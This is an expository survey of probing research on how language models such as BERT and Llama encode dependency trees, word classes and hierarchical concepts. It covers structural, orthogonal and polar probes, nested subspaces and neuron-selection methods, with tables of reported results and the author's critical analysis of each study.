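| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
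| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% |

Linking each word to the next gets almost half the edges right, so the scores are less impressive than they look. The most useful baseline is the random LSTM, which has the same structure as ELMo's layer 1. ELMo's layer 1 scores 17 points higher because of training. BERT's best layers are near the middle of the network, at layer 7 of 12 in the base model and layers 15 and 16 of 24 in the large one.

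Hewitt and Manning then limited the number of rows in B. Accuracy stopped rising at 64 or 128 rows, and they note "with curiosity" that this point was about the same for all three models.

The structural probe needs more dimensions than a head-finding probe partly because it has to fit the whole tree. A head-finding probe only has to rank a word's head above the other candidates, while the structural probe has to get the distance right between every pair of words, including those at opposite ends of the sentence. No probe can fit all the distances in a 40-word sentence exactly with fewer than 39 dimensions.

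The two figures also come from different methods. Hernandez and Andreas used a neural network that could combine two words' vectors freely, and they accepted a loss of up to 5 points. The structural probe can use only the length of the difference between the vectors, and it stops improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions.

### Separate directions for syntax and word meaning

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, rewrote the probe so that its dimensions are easier to count and compare. Any matrix B can be split into a rotation, a separate stretching of each axis, and a second rotation. The second rotation doesn't change any lengths, so it can be dropped, and the predicted distance becomes

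‖d ⊙ Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Here Vᵀ rotates the space, and d is a list of weights, one for each rotated axis. An axis with weight zero does not affect the distance. On BERT-large, this orthogonal probe was as accurate as the original: it got 82.5% of edges correct, and the original got 82.3%.

Most of the weights went to zero in training. For tree distance, 189 of the 1,024 axes remained, with a correlation of 0.842. A penalty on the weights reduced the number further:

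| Axes left | Distance correlation |
|---|---|
| 189 | 0.842 |
| 76 | 0.835 |
| 21 | 0.784 |
| 14 | 0.746 |

Twenty-one axes, the most needed for finding heads, therefore capture much of the tree's geometry but not all of it. Depth requires far fewer axes. A single axis gave a correlation of 0.822, compared with 0.858 for 137 axes.

The tree is in a small subspace, but the axes of that subspace are distributed over many neurons. When Limisiewicz and Mareček left out the rotation and let the probe weight only individual neurons, the best correlation for tree distance fell from 0.842 to 0.513.

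They also trained one rotation for several tasks at once, with separate weights for each. One task was distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree from general to specific, so that *dog* comes under *animal*. Another was the number of positions between two words in the sentence, and a third was distance in randomly generated trees. The table shows how many axes each pair of tasks shared at layer 16, with the total for each task on the diagonal.

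| | Dependency | WordNet | Position | Random trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | 126 | 0 | 23 | 30 |
| WordNet | | 131 | 7 | 19 |
| Position | | | 70 | 50 |
| Random trees | | | | 262 |

The dependency and WordNet tasks shared no axes, whereas random selection would have given them about 16 in common. The shared rotation doesn't prevent tasks from sharing axes, since dependency and position overlap more than expected by chance, probably because a word's head is often nearby. Coenen and colleagues compared the structural probe with their own probe for word senses and also found signs that the two subspaces are perpendicular.

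The separation is weaker in BERT's first layer and almost disappears in its last. Limisiewicz and Mareček also caution that other annotations of syntax or word meaning might overlap.

### A subspace shared between languages

Multilingual BERT was trained on text in 104 languages, without labels showing which sentences were translations of each other. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) trained structural probes on 11 of these languages to test whether the model represents their dependency trees in the same subspace. If it does, a probe trained on some languages should also work on a language it wasn't trained on.

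| Training data for the probe | Average edges correct |
|---|---|
| The test language | 76.8% |
| All 11 languages | 74.1% |
| The 10 other languages | 70.4% |
| The best single other language | 68.5% |

On a copy of the model with random attention layers, structural probes averaged only 52.9%. A probe trained without data from the test language still achieved about 70% of the possible improvement over the baselines. The overlap between languages is only partial and varies a lot. For Chinese, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 51.3% when the probe had no Chinese training data, only 7 points above the baseline of linking each word to the next. The best layers were 7 and 8, and accuracy again stopped rising at a rank of about 64 or 128.

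Shared word order could explain some of this transfer, so Chi and colleagues tested it with French adjectives, which can come before or after the noun. Probes trained on languages that almost always put the adjective first found 84% of the edges for adjectives before the noun and 86% for those after it. At least for this relation, the subspace doesn't depend on the order of the two words.

Chi and colleagues also subtracted each dependent's vector from its head's vector inside the subspace and plotted the differences. English and French differences fell into shared clusters that mostly matched dependency labels such as subject and object, although the probe was trained only on distances.

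### Adding the type and direction of edges

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) builds this pattern into the probe. The polar probe uses the distance between two words to predict whether an edge connects them, and the direction of B(hᵢ − hⱼ) to predict the edge's label. A second loss term pushes edges with the same label to point the same way and edges with different labels to be perpendicular. The average of all edges with a given label, such as *subject*, then serves as that label's prototype. A new edge gets the label of the prototype it is most nearly parallel to, and whether it points in the same or the opposite direction shows which word is the head.

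On BERT-large, the polar probe identified the edge, its direction and its label all correctly for 70.2% of words. It did less well on the 7-billion-parameter versions of two newer and much larger models, Llama 2 (62.9%) and Mistral (60.6%). These models process text from left to right, so a word's vector contains nothing about the words after it, which probably makes syntactic heads harder to find. On Llama 2, the probe worked best with 128 dimensions and found edges about as well as the structural probe.

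Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how well direction alone separates labels, using a score on which 50% is chance. The polar probe reached 95%, the untransformed vectors 80% and the structural probe 74%. The structural probe, which is trained only on distances, separates the labels less well than the untransformed vectors do, so the clusters that Chi and colleagues saw are a weak effect.

A trained probe has to compromise between the two parts of the polar code, because they can't both hold exactly. In *big old dog*, both adjectives have the same label and the same head. If both edges had length 1 and pointed the same way, *big* and *old* would be at the same point, though they should be two edges apart. An exact fit to squared distance needs a new direction for every edge, but the polar code uses the same direction for all edges with the same label.

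*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to semantic relations in short descriptions, such as which object is to the left of another. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and true distances peaked at about 0.80, and about 32 dimensions gave most of the achievable accuracy. Accuracy fell as the descriptions grew. For some relations, the score for relation type fell by more than half with two more entities.

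### A parser and a curved distance

Hewitt and Manning's way of training the probe is unusual, and Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, asked whether it has any advantage over a standard parser. Their parser uses the same matrix B and the same distance. Only the loss is different:

Σ d_B over the edges of the true tree − Σ d_B over the edges of the predicted tree.

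The predicted tree is the minimum spanning tree, so the loss is zero when it matches the correct tree. Long distances don't have to be correct, as long as the right neighbours are closest. On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the parser found more edges than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recalculated the distances from the predicted trees, the difference in correlation almost disappeared.

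They conclude that a probe should be an ordinary parser unless there is a good reason for something else. This is a fair objection to using the structural probe as a measuring tool, since the probe underestimates how many edges a linear map can recover. But the parser also finds its trees in a linear subspace, so its success supports the claim that such a subspace exists. It leaves in doubt whether the full set of distances matters. Hewitt and Manning answer that they meant to test the stricter hypothesis that the subspace encodes all the distances, and that a more powerful probe would almost certainly parse better.

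White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, challenged the linearity itself. They replaced the distance with several curved alternatives that have the same number of parameters. The most successful was

d² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ²),

which grows quickly at first and then levels off. It found more edges in all six languages they tested, with a rise from 58.0% to 62.8% in English. White and colleagues infer that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly, perhaps because the formula resembles the one by which BERT's layers decide how much weight to give each word.

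The formula doesn't support that inference. The curved distance always rises when the linear one does, so for a given B both rank word pairs in the same order and produce the same spanning tree. The matrix learned with the curved distance would therefore score the same 62.8% in the ordinary linear probe. The gain must come from training. Because the curve levels off, distant pairs have little effect on B, and training concentrates on close ones, much as it does in the parser. White and colleagues suggest that this focus on close pairs explains why their probe had the best distance correlation in only two languages.

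### Word meaning and word order

A probe might also guess edges from word meanings, since someone who knows that dogs chase cats can link the three words without any grammar. To check this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 representations of normal sentences. They then tested the probes on sentences in which they had replaced many words with invented ones that kept the grammatical endings, so that *The dog chases cats* might become *The blick fomps snerds*.

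On the nonsense sentences, the parser-style probe's accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points, but BERT remained 20.4 points ahead of a baseline made from static vectors and word positions. With the structural probe, BERT's correlation on ordinary sentences was 0.078 higher than that of a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common tree for each sentence length. On the nonsense sentences, this lead shrank to 0.037, and GPT-2 fell behind the baseline.

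The probes clearly use word meaning to some extent, but how much is less clear, because invented words are also unfamiliar to both the model and the probe. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell say that the probes may be at fault and that a fair test of the models would require training on nonsense too. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence that probes don't rely mainly on familiar combinations of words. It found that accuracy hardly depends on how predictable the words are in their context, whereas such reliance should have caused more errors on surprising words.

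Word order is a bigger problem. In the same experiments, accuracy on the edge between subject and verb fell by about 40 points when adverbs separated them by three positions, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*. Accuracy also fell for edges deep in the tree, and at a depth of 10 the probes did no better than the untransformed vectors. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most edges in the training data join neighbouring words, so the probes may learn to prefer such edges.

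In *The mouse by the cat moves*, where a short phrase separates the subject from its verb, the probes tended to link *moves* to *cat* as well as to *mouse*. They made this mistake less often on BERT-large than on models that read from left to right. Hewitt and Manning had suggested that tree distance could explain how a model picks the right verb form in such sentences, since the verb is closer in the tree to its subject than to the noun in between. But the measured distances are least reliable in these sentences, so the suggestion needs support from experiments that edit the vectors and check the model's choice of verb form.

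## Evidence from nested probes: general word classes and their subclasses

Part-of-speech tags come in groups. The Penn Treebank, for example, has four tags for nouns and six for verbs. Hernandez and Andreas used nested probes to test whether the subspaces in ELMo and BERT have a similar structure. They found a subspace for all the tags, then searched inside it for a smaller one that is enough to distinguish the kinds of noun, or the kinds of verb. In many layers, the smaller subspace had about half as many dimensions as the full one. Later studies describe a different kind of hierarchy among word meanings, in which the direction for a general concept such as *animal* is at right angles to the directions that separate kinds of animal.

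### The nesting test

Hernandez and Andreas created smaller tagging tasks by keeping a few related tags and replacing all the others with a single label, "N/A".

| Task | Tags kept |
|---|---|
| Nouns | NN (singular), NNS (plural), NNP (singular proper noun), NNPS (plural proper noun) |
| Proper nouns | NNP, NNPS |
| Verbs | VB (base form), VBD (past), VBG (*-ing* form), VBN (past participle), VBP and VBZ (present) |
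| Present-tense verbs | VBG, VBP, VBZ |

In *The dog chases cats*, the correct labels for the noun task are N/A, NN, N/A and NNS. "Present-tense" is a loose name for a group that includes VBG, because VBG also covers *chasing* in *was chasing*.

The search for nouns has four steps:

1. Find a subspace of at most 10 dimensions from which a neural network can predict all the tags.
2. Map every word's vector into that subspace and discard the rest of the vector.
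3. Train new probes for the noun task on the reduced vectors, and find the smallest number of dimensions that gives at least 95% accuracy.
4. Map the vectors into this smaller subspace and repeat the search for proper nouns.

The search for verbs works the same way and ends with present-tense verbs. Each probe receives only what the previous step kept, so any subspace it finds must lie inside the previous one.

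Hernandez and Andreas found such a chain of subspaces in many layers, but not all. Where they found one, the noun and verb subspaces had roughly half the rank of the tag subspace. In layers 0, 1 and 4 of BERT, they found no low-dimensional subspace for nouns inside the tag subspace. They also searched the full vectors of BERT's last layer, without nesting, and found that verbs needed 3 dimensions and nouns 4, compared with 10 for all the tags. They call these two subspaces verbspace and nounspace, and later delete them to see which predictions change.

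### An example with four classes

Suppose a model has two neurons and places four classes of word around these points:

| Class | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | 1 | 0 |
| Plural noun | −1 | 0 |
| Present verb | 0 | 1 |
| Past verb | 0 | −1 |

Individual words lie up to 0.4 away from the point for their class. The noun task then needs only one dimension, neuron 1. Singular nouns have values from 0.6 to 1.4, plural nouns from −1.4 to −0.6, and all verbs fall between −0.4 and 0.4, where the probe can answer N/A. The verb task needs only neuron 2.

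Telling all four classes apart takes both dimensions. The best single direction is (3, 1)/√10, which puts the classes at about 0.95, −0.95, 0.32 and −0.32. Neighbouring classes are then only 0.63 apart, and each extends 0.4 to either side, so they overlap. (If every word lay exactly on its class's point, this one direction would be enough, which is why the scatter matters.)

This is the pattern Hernandez and Andreas report, with a subspace for each word class that has half the rank of the whole.

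### What the drop in rank shows

Part of the result follows from how the tasks are defined. A probe that predicts all the tags can also do the noun task if we change each non-noun tag in its output to N/A. This change can only remove errors, such as confusing an adverb with a preposition. The tag subspace therefore always contains enough information to do the noun task at least as accurately as tagging. The finding is that a much smaller part of that subspace is enough.

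A task with fewer labels might need fewer dimensions whichever labels it keeps. A suitable control would keep four unrelated tags, such as prepositions, past-tense verbs, plural nouns and adverbs, and merge the rest. In the example with two neurons, a similar control that keeps singular nouns and past verbs, and merges plural nouns with present verbs, needs both dimensions. If unrelated tags in BERT also needed more dimensions than the noun tags, the drop in rank would be evidence that BERT groups nouns together. Hernandez and Andreas report no such control for the nesting test, so some of the drop may come from the smaller number of labels.

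The fixed threshold of 95% is another difficulty, because the earlier search for tags used a relative one, within 5 points of each layer's best accuracy. Hernandez and Andreas treat the two criteria as equivalent because their early experiments gave nearly perfect accuracy on the smaller tasks. They add that the probe can't always reach 95% on the full set of tags. In BERT it never can, because the reduced probes tag 81% to 88% of words correctly, so even the full vectors give at most about 93%. The size of the first subspace in BERT, and therefore of half of it, depends on what the search does when it fails to reach the threshold. Half would be 5 dimensions if the first subspace had the limit of 10, but 2 if it had the 4 that layer 0 needed under the earlier criterion.

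The threshold could also explain the failure for nouns in BERT's layer 0. Because this layer has no context, at least 14% of the tags predicted from it are wrong, whatever the number of dimensions. If more than about a third of these errors involve a noun, no subspace can reach 95% on the noun task. The failure would then be due to missing information, not to how the layer arranges the information it has. This explanation is weaker for layer 4, where as few as 7% of the tags may be wrong, because most of those errors would have to involve nouns.

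The threshold is also stricter for some tasks than for others, because a probe gets credit for every word it correctly labels N/A. The table is based on round figures for how common each class is in newspaper text, and on the assumption that the probe never gives a noun or verb tag to a word outside the class.

| Task | Share of words | Accuracy if the probe always answers N/A | Share of the class it must get right to reach 95% |
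|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 30% | 70% | 83% |
| Verbs | 13% | 87% | 62% |
| Proper nouns | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Present-tense verbs | 5% | 95% | 0% |

Nouns are the hardest of the four, which may be why the reported failures are for nouns. A probe for present-tense verbs could pass without learning anything, so the last step of the verb chain is weak evidence unless the probes far exceeded the threshold. The results for all nouns and all verbs are more informative, and the direct search of BERT's last layer supports them.

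### Hierarchy among word meanings

Subspaces can form a hierarchy when one contains another. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) propose a different kind of hierarchy, based on angles. They study the output layer of newer language models, which has a fixed vector g(y) for each word or word piece y in the vocabulary. If the model's final vector at some position is ℓ, the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(ℓ·g(y)).

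They define a hierarchy by sets of words. *Mammal* is subordinate to *animal* because every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal. A vector v represents *animal* if adding it to ℓ makes animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of different kinds of animal. Adding v multiplies the score of each word y by exp(v·g(y)), so the ratio between the probabilities of *dog* and *sparrow* stays the same only if both words have the same dot product with v. In the ideal case, v has the same dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with all other words.

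From this definition, Park and colleagues prove that each refinement of a concept is orthogonal to the concept itself:

v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0

v_animal · (v_bird − v_mammal) = 0

In a simple example, *dog* is at (1, 1), *sparrow* is at (1, −1) and *lamp* is at (0, 0). The vector for *animal* is (1, 0), and its dot product is 1 with both animals and 0 with *lamp*. The vectors for *mammal* and *bird* are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Because mammals are animals, the *mammal* vector shares a component with the *animal* vector, so the two are not perpendicular. The part that *mammal* adds, (0, 1), is perpendicular to *animal*.

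Angles in this space depend on a convention. Stretching or skewing all the output vectors, with a compensating change to ℓ, changes the angles but leaves every probability the same. Park and colleagues fix the convention by whitening the output vectors, which means centring and rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions.

They tested the theory on Gemma 2B, a small open model, using 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet. They estimated each concept's vector from some of its words and tested it on the others. A perfect member of the concept would score 1 and an unrelated word 0. For most noun concepts, the test words scored close to 1 and random words scored close to 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the output vectors among the words. Results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were similar.

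### Could the right angles be an artefact?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this orthogonality is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. A short calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose every word had a random vector of length 1, with so many dimensions that any two of them were almost perpendicular. Let a be the average of the vectors for n animal words, and m the average for the k of those words that are mammals. Then a·a = 1/n. The product a·m is also 1/n, because each of the k shared words contributes 1/(nk). It follows that

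a·(m − a) = 1/n − 1/n = 0,

although the vectors contain no information about animals. The right angle arises because the same mammal words went into both averages.

Park, the first author of the original paper, replied with an experiment that removes this overlap by splitting the data used to estimate the vectors. If the two averages in the calculation above were taken over separate words, a·m would be 0 and a·(m − a) would be −1/n, so a and m − a would no longer be orthogonal. In the experiment, the shuffled vectors lost their orthogonality in this way, but the model's real output vectors stayed orthogonal. The reply answers the objection about shared words but does not explain why the model has this geometry.

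### An explanation from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace the geometry to how often words appear near one another. They assume that, after correcting for how common each word is, co-occurrence depends on the number of links between two words in WordNet's hierarchy and falls as that number grows. In Wikipedia, the average strength of co-occurrence fell by about 70% with each extra link. They measure it by

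M = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j),

where P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. M is zero for two words that occur together only as often as chance would predict.

Their theory applies directly to word2vec, an older method for making static word vectors, because the co-occurrence table largely determines those vectors. Here is an invented table for four words, in which the closest relatives have the highest values:

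| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **flower** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **tree** | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **bird** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **fish** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

An eigenvector of this table is a list of four numbers that all scale by the same factor when the list is multiplied by the table. That factor is its eigenvalue.

| Pattern | flower | tree | bird | fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
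| All the same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Plants against animals | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| Flower against tree | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bird against fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

For *flower*, the second pattern gives 4 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 4, and the third gives 4 − 2 = 2. The second pattern, which is the broad contrast, has the larger eigenvalue because the terms for *flower* and *tree* add, while in the third they partly cancel. Word vectors with d dimensions keep the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues. With two dimensions, the vectors for these four words would keep the difference between plants and animals but lose the one between birds and fish.

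Nava and Wyart prove the same result for symmetrical trees of any depth, and their proof also covers the words for the general concepts. The strongest pattern has the same sign for every word and varies only with a word's level in the tree. Of the patterns that separate branches, the strongest splits the tree at the top, and the leading patterns for smaller branches follow, from the largest branch to the smallest.

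To test this, they sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet and compared the main directions of the words' vectors with those the theory predicts. A perfect match scored 1, and random directions scored k/15 when k of the 15 possible directions were compared. Word2vec-type vectors and Gemma 2B's output vectors matched the predictions much better than shuffled vectors did. Vectors from the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model matched much less well, but still better than shuffled vectors.

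Nava and Wyart then built artificial vectors from the fitted co-occurrence curve alone and repeated the orthogonality test of Park and colleagues. The refinements were close to perpendicular to their parent concepts, as in Gemma, though not exactly so, even without noise. They conclude that a model can acquire this geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchies. That seems right for the output layer, but their theory doesn't cover how transformers learn, and it leaves out ambiguous words and the effect of context, which are central to BERT.

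### Hierarchies in the middle layers

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models. For a prompt such as *Tokyo is part of*, they used a linear map to approximate how the vector for *Tokyo* in an earlier layer determines the vector for *Japan* in a later one. Reversing the map gave a direction in the earlier layer for "part of Japan". They then tested whether these directions could identify a word's parent concept in parts of the hierarchy not used to fit the map.

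In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the directions identified the right parent 75% of the time. Subtracting the direction for one parent and adding the direction for another made the model rank the new parent above the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random changes of the same size. On examples that all four models got right, the directions for Qwen3 14B identified 80% of the parents of organisms, but edits succeeded only 12% of the time.

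Some edits also affected higher levels of the hierarchy. When Sakata and colleagues edited a model to place the city of Tiberias in Morocco instead of Israel, the model also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia. Across all edits of this kind to places in Llama 3.1, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. The continent must often have changed when the country did not, so the effect can't just pass up the hierarchy one level at a time. When the old and new countries were in the same region, the model kept the right region and continent 85% of the time.

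Reading and editing both worked best with maps of rank 150 to 250, far more than the 3 or 4 dimensions of verbspace and nounspace. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because Sakata and colleagues looked for the rank with the best scores, while Hernandez and Andreas looked for the smallest rank with acceptable accuracy. The tasks also differ greatly in size, with only four noun tags but over 200 possible parents for the places at the lowest level.

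Each type of concept had largely its own subspace. A map fitted to one type could often identify parents in another, but edits based on it usually failed. Concepts were nevertheless arranged similarly within these subspaces. Sakata and colleagues compared the shapes formed by the concept vectors by recording how clusters merge and loops appear as one joins increasingly distant points. The average difference between two types of concept was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a type of concept and random vectors or ordinary text.

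### From word meanings to grammatical classes

Evidence about the hierarchy of word meanings may not apply to grammar. In BERT-large, for example, Limisiewicz and Mareček's probes used separate axes for WordNet and for dependency trees. The newer studies also mostly leave out grammatical form. Park and colleagues put the singular and plural forms of a noun in the same set, and did the same with the tenses of a verb, so their vector for *dog* is an average over *dog* and *dogs*. Nava and Wyart tested only nouns, and Sakata and colleagues tested mostly named things and their categories.

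In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied models that learn to predict the next word. They based their theory on a table of which words can follow which contexts. This suits word classes better than counting nearby words does, because words like *chased* and *followed* may rarely appear close together, but both can come after *the dog*. Under simplifying assumptions, the main directions of this table determine the word vectors, and the model learns the strongest directions first.

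They built such tables from two collections of text, each with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts, and grouped the words by whether they were positive or negative along the strongest directions. Single directions had no clear meaning, but combinations of five to seven gave recognisable groups, including past-tense verbs, present-tense verbs and prepositions. Broad classes such as verbs needed fewer directions than narrow ones such as past-tense verbs.

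This result and the nesting result, in which the narrower task needs fewer dimensions, can both hold in the same model because the two studies count different things. Zhao and Thrampoulidis count the directions needed to pick out one class from all other words. A narrower class can need more directions, since picking out past-tense verbs means separating verbs from other words and then past from present. The verb task of Hernandez and Andreas requires the probe to tell six kinds of verb apart, so it includes all the distinctions in the present-tense task and several more.

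The theory is only loosely connected to BERT. It assumes that word vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, and BERT-base has far fewer. It also describes models that use only the preceding text, while BERT uses the text on both sides of a word. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found meaningful groups in the word vectors of GPT-2, which also has fewer dimensions than words, so the first assumption may not be essential.

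It is still an open question whether BERT represents refinements of grammatical classes as orthogonal to the classes themselves. Past-tense verbs are a subset of verbs, so by Park and colleagues' definition, the difference between past and present should be orthogonal to the vector for verbs in general. The definition fits grammatical tags less well than animal categories because it assigns words to fixed sets, while a word like *love* can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another.

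The nesting test measures only rank, so it can't show whether the direction that separates nouns from other words is at right angles to the directions that separate one kind of noun from another. Applying an invertible linear map to all of BERT's vectors would preserve the rank of every subspace and keep the smaller subspaces inside the larger ones, but it generally wouldn't preserve right angles. A direct test would have to measure the angles between these directions in BERT.

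## Evidence from selecting and silencing neurons

A feature can lie in a subspace of a few dimensions and still depend on hundreds of neurons. Researchers count these neurons by silencing them (setting them to zero) and measuring how far a probe's accuracy falls, or by training probes on small selections of them. Hernandez and Andreas could cut BERT's vectors from 768 neurons to 512 before a probe for part-of-speech tags lost much accuracy. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, found that about 35 neurons are enough for a single attribute such as tense or gender. Both figures are upper limits, and they come from different tasks and kinds of probe.

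### Silencing neurons one at a time

Hernandez and Andreas started with a trained probe whose linear map reduces BERT's vectors to 10 dimensions, which is enough to come within 5 points of the best accuracy on tags and dependency labels. They kept the map and the probe fixed and searched as follows:

1. Set one neuron to zero in every word's vector and measure the probe's accuracy on the development set.
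2. Restore that neuron and do the same for each of the others.
3. Permanently silence the neuron whose removal did the least harm, and record the accuracy on the test set.
4. Repeat with the remaining neurons until none are left.

For vectors of 768 numbers, this search takes 768 + 767 + … + 1 = 295,296 measurements on the development set, which is feasible only because the probe is never retrained.

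For tags, every layer of BERT could lose 256 of its 768 neurons without a significant drop in accuracy. For dependency labels, accuracy began to fall immediately, though slowly in most layers. With about 256 neurons left, the probes were still more than 70% accurate on both tasks in every layer except 8 and 12, where accuracy fell fastest. Hernandez and Andreas suggest that information about word class and dependency labels becomes more distributed as BERT processes a sentence.

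To stay within 5 points of the best accuracy, the probes needed far more neurons than directions. They needed more than half of the neurons, but 10 or fewer directions were enough when each direction could combine all the neurons.

Hernandez and Andreas point out that the result is an upper bound, because a smaller set of neurons might do just as well. Their greedy search takes the best single step each time and never restores a silenced neuron, so it can miss good combinations.

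Keeping the probe fixed also inflates the count of necessary neurons. Suppose two neurons both have the value 5 for singular nouns and 7 for plural nouns. Either one is enough to distinguish singular from plural. A probe trained on both might add the two values and classify a noun as plural if the sum is above 12. If we set either neuron to zero, the sums become 5 and 7, and the probe classifies every noun as singular. The test would therefore count both neurons as necessary, but a new probe could use the remaining neuron alone with a cut-off of 6. Even the old probe would work if we replaced the silenced neuron's value with its average, 6, instead of zero.

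### Dimension selection

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with no neurons and adding the most useful ones. With ordinary probes, this would require training a new probe for each set of neurons considered. Choosing 50 of 768 neurons one at a time would take more than 37,000 probes for each attribute.

They avoided this with a probe that needs training only once. It assumes that the vectors of all words with a given value v of an attribute, such as past tense, form a bell-shaped cloud known as a multivariate Gaussian. The cloud has a centre μ_v and a table Σ_v, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together. For a word with vector h, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each value:

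p(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_w p(w) N(h; μ_w, Σ_w),

where N is the height of the Gaussian at h, p(v) is how common the value is, and the sum in the denominator runs over all values w of the attribute.

A Gaussian over many neurons contains a Gaussian for every subset of them. To get the probe for neurons 3, 80 and 412, one keeps those three entries of μ_v and those three rows and columns of Σ_v, and ignores the rest. As an example with a single neuron, suppose its average is 1 for past-tense verbs and −1 for present-tense verbs, with a variance of 1 in both groups, and that the two tenses are equally common. The formula then simplifies to

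p(past | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)),

so a verb with the value x = 1 is in the past tense with a probability of 88%.

The search begins with the neuron that gives the best predictions on held-out words. It then adds whichever neuron improves them most, and continues until it has 50. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues ran it for 36 languages on the last layer of multilingual BERT and on fastText's static vectors. They scored each selection C by the share of the uncertainty about the attribute that it removes,

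[H(V) − H(V | h_C)] / H(V),

which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 if the neurons are no help. They prefer this to accuracy, which can mislead when one value is very common. For Latin, their probe was right slightly more than 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value would have done about as well.

On average, BERT needed about 35 neurons to encode an attribute and fastText about 10. More neurons brought only small gains. With two neurons, fastText removed 31% of the uncertainty, about twice as much as BERT, but with 50 neurons its lead was only 5 points. For English tense, two of BERT's neurons largely separated past from present. This is easier than finding past-tense verbs in a text, because the data include only words that have a tense, so the probe doesn't have to tell verbs from nouns.

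The figure of 35 may also be more than needed, because the search is greedy and real vectors are unlikely to follow a Gaussian exactly. Adding a neuron that fits the Gaussian assumption badly can lower the score, even though an extra neuron can't reduce the information available. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore report the best score achieved by any part of each selection, and they expect a better model of the vectors to extract more information from the same neurons.

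### Why one search finds 512 neurons and the other 35

Part of the gap comes from the tasks. A tag probe has to separate 45 tags, so it must distinguish word classes as well as number, tense and other contrasts within them. If ten such contrasts each had 35 neurons of their own, tagging would need at least 350. Even for a single attribute, more values seem to require more neurons. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) found that gender information was more spread out in Russian and Polish, which have three genders in their data, than in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two.

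The probes differ as well. Hernandez and Andreas silenced neurons under a probe trained on all 768, while the Gaussian probe adapts to each selection. An experiment by Stańczak and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They drew random sets of neurons from multilingual BERT and measured the share of uncertainty that three kinds of linear probe removed:

| Neurons kept | Probe trained on all 768 | Probe trained on varying sets | Probe retrained for each set |
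|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.28 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 50 | −0.18 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 100 | −0.06 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 768 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

A negative score means the probe was confidently wrong so often that guessing from the frequency of each value would have been better. A probe retrained on 100 neurons did almost as well as the fixed probe did with 500.

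The first column is an average over 29 combinations of language and attribute, and the other two cover only six of these because retraining is slow. With 250 neurons, the probe trained on varying sets scored 0.58 on the six and 0.54 on all 29, so the six seem only slightly easier than the rest. Random sets probably exaggerate the harm from using a fixed probe, because Hernandez and Andreas removed the neurons least useful to their probe.

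The two studies also use different standards for "enough". Hernandez and Andreas require accuracy within 5 points of the best, while Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' figure of 35 marks roughly where a curve flattens out. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also report that 50 neurons gave about the same accuracy as the full vector. But matching the full vector's accuracy may not be difficult, because their probe performs poorly with many neurons. In tests by Stańczak and colleagues, its score fell far below zero on the full vector.

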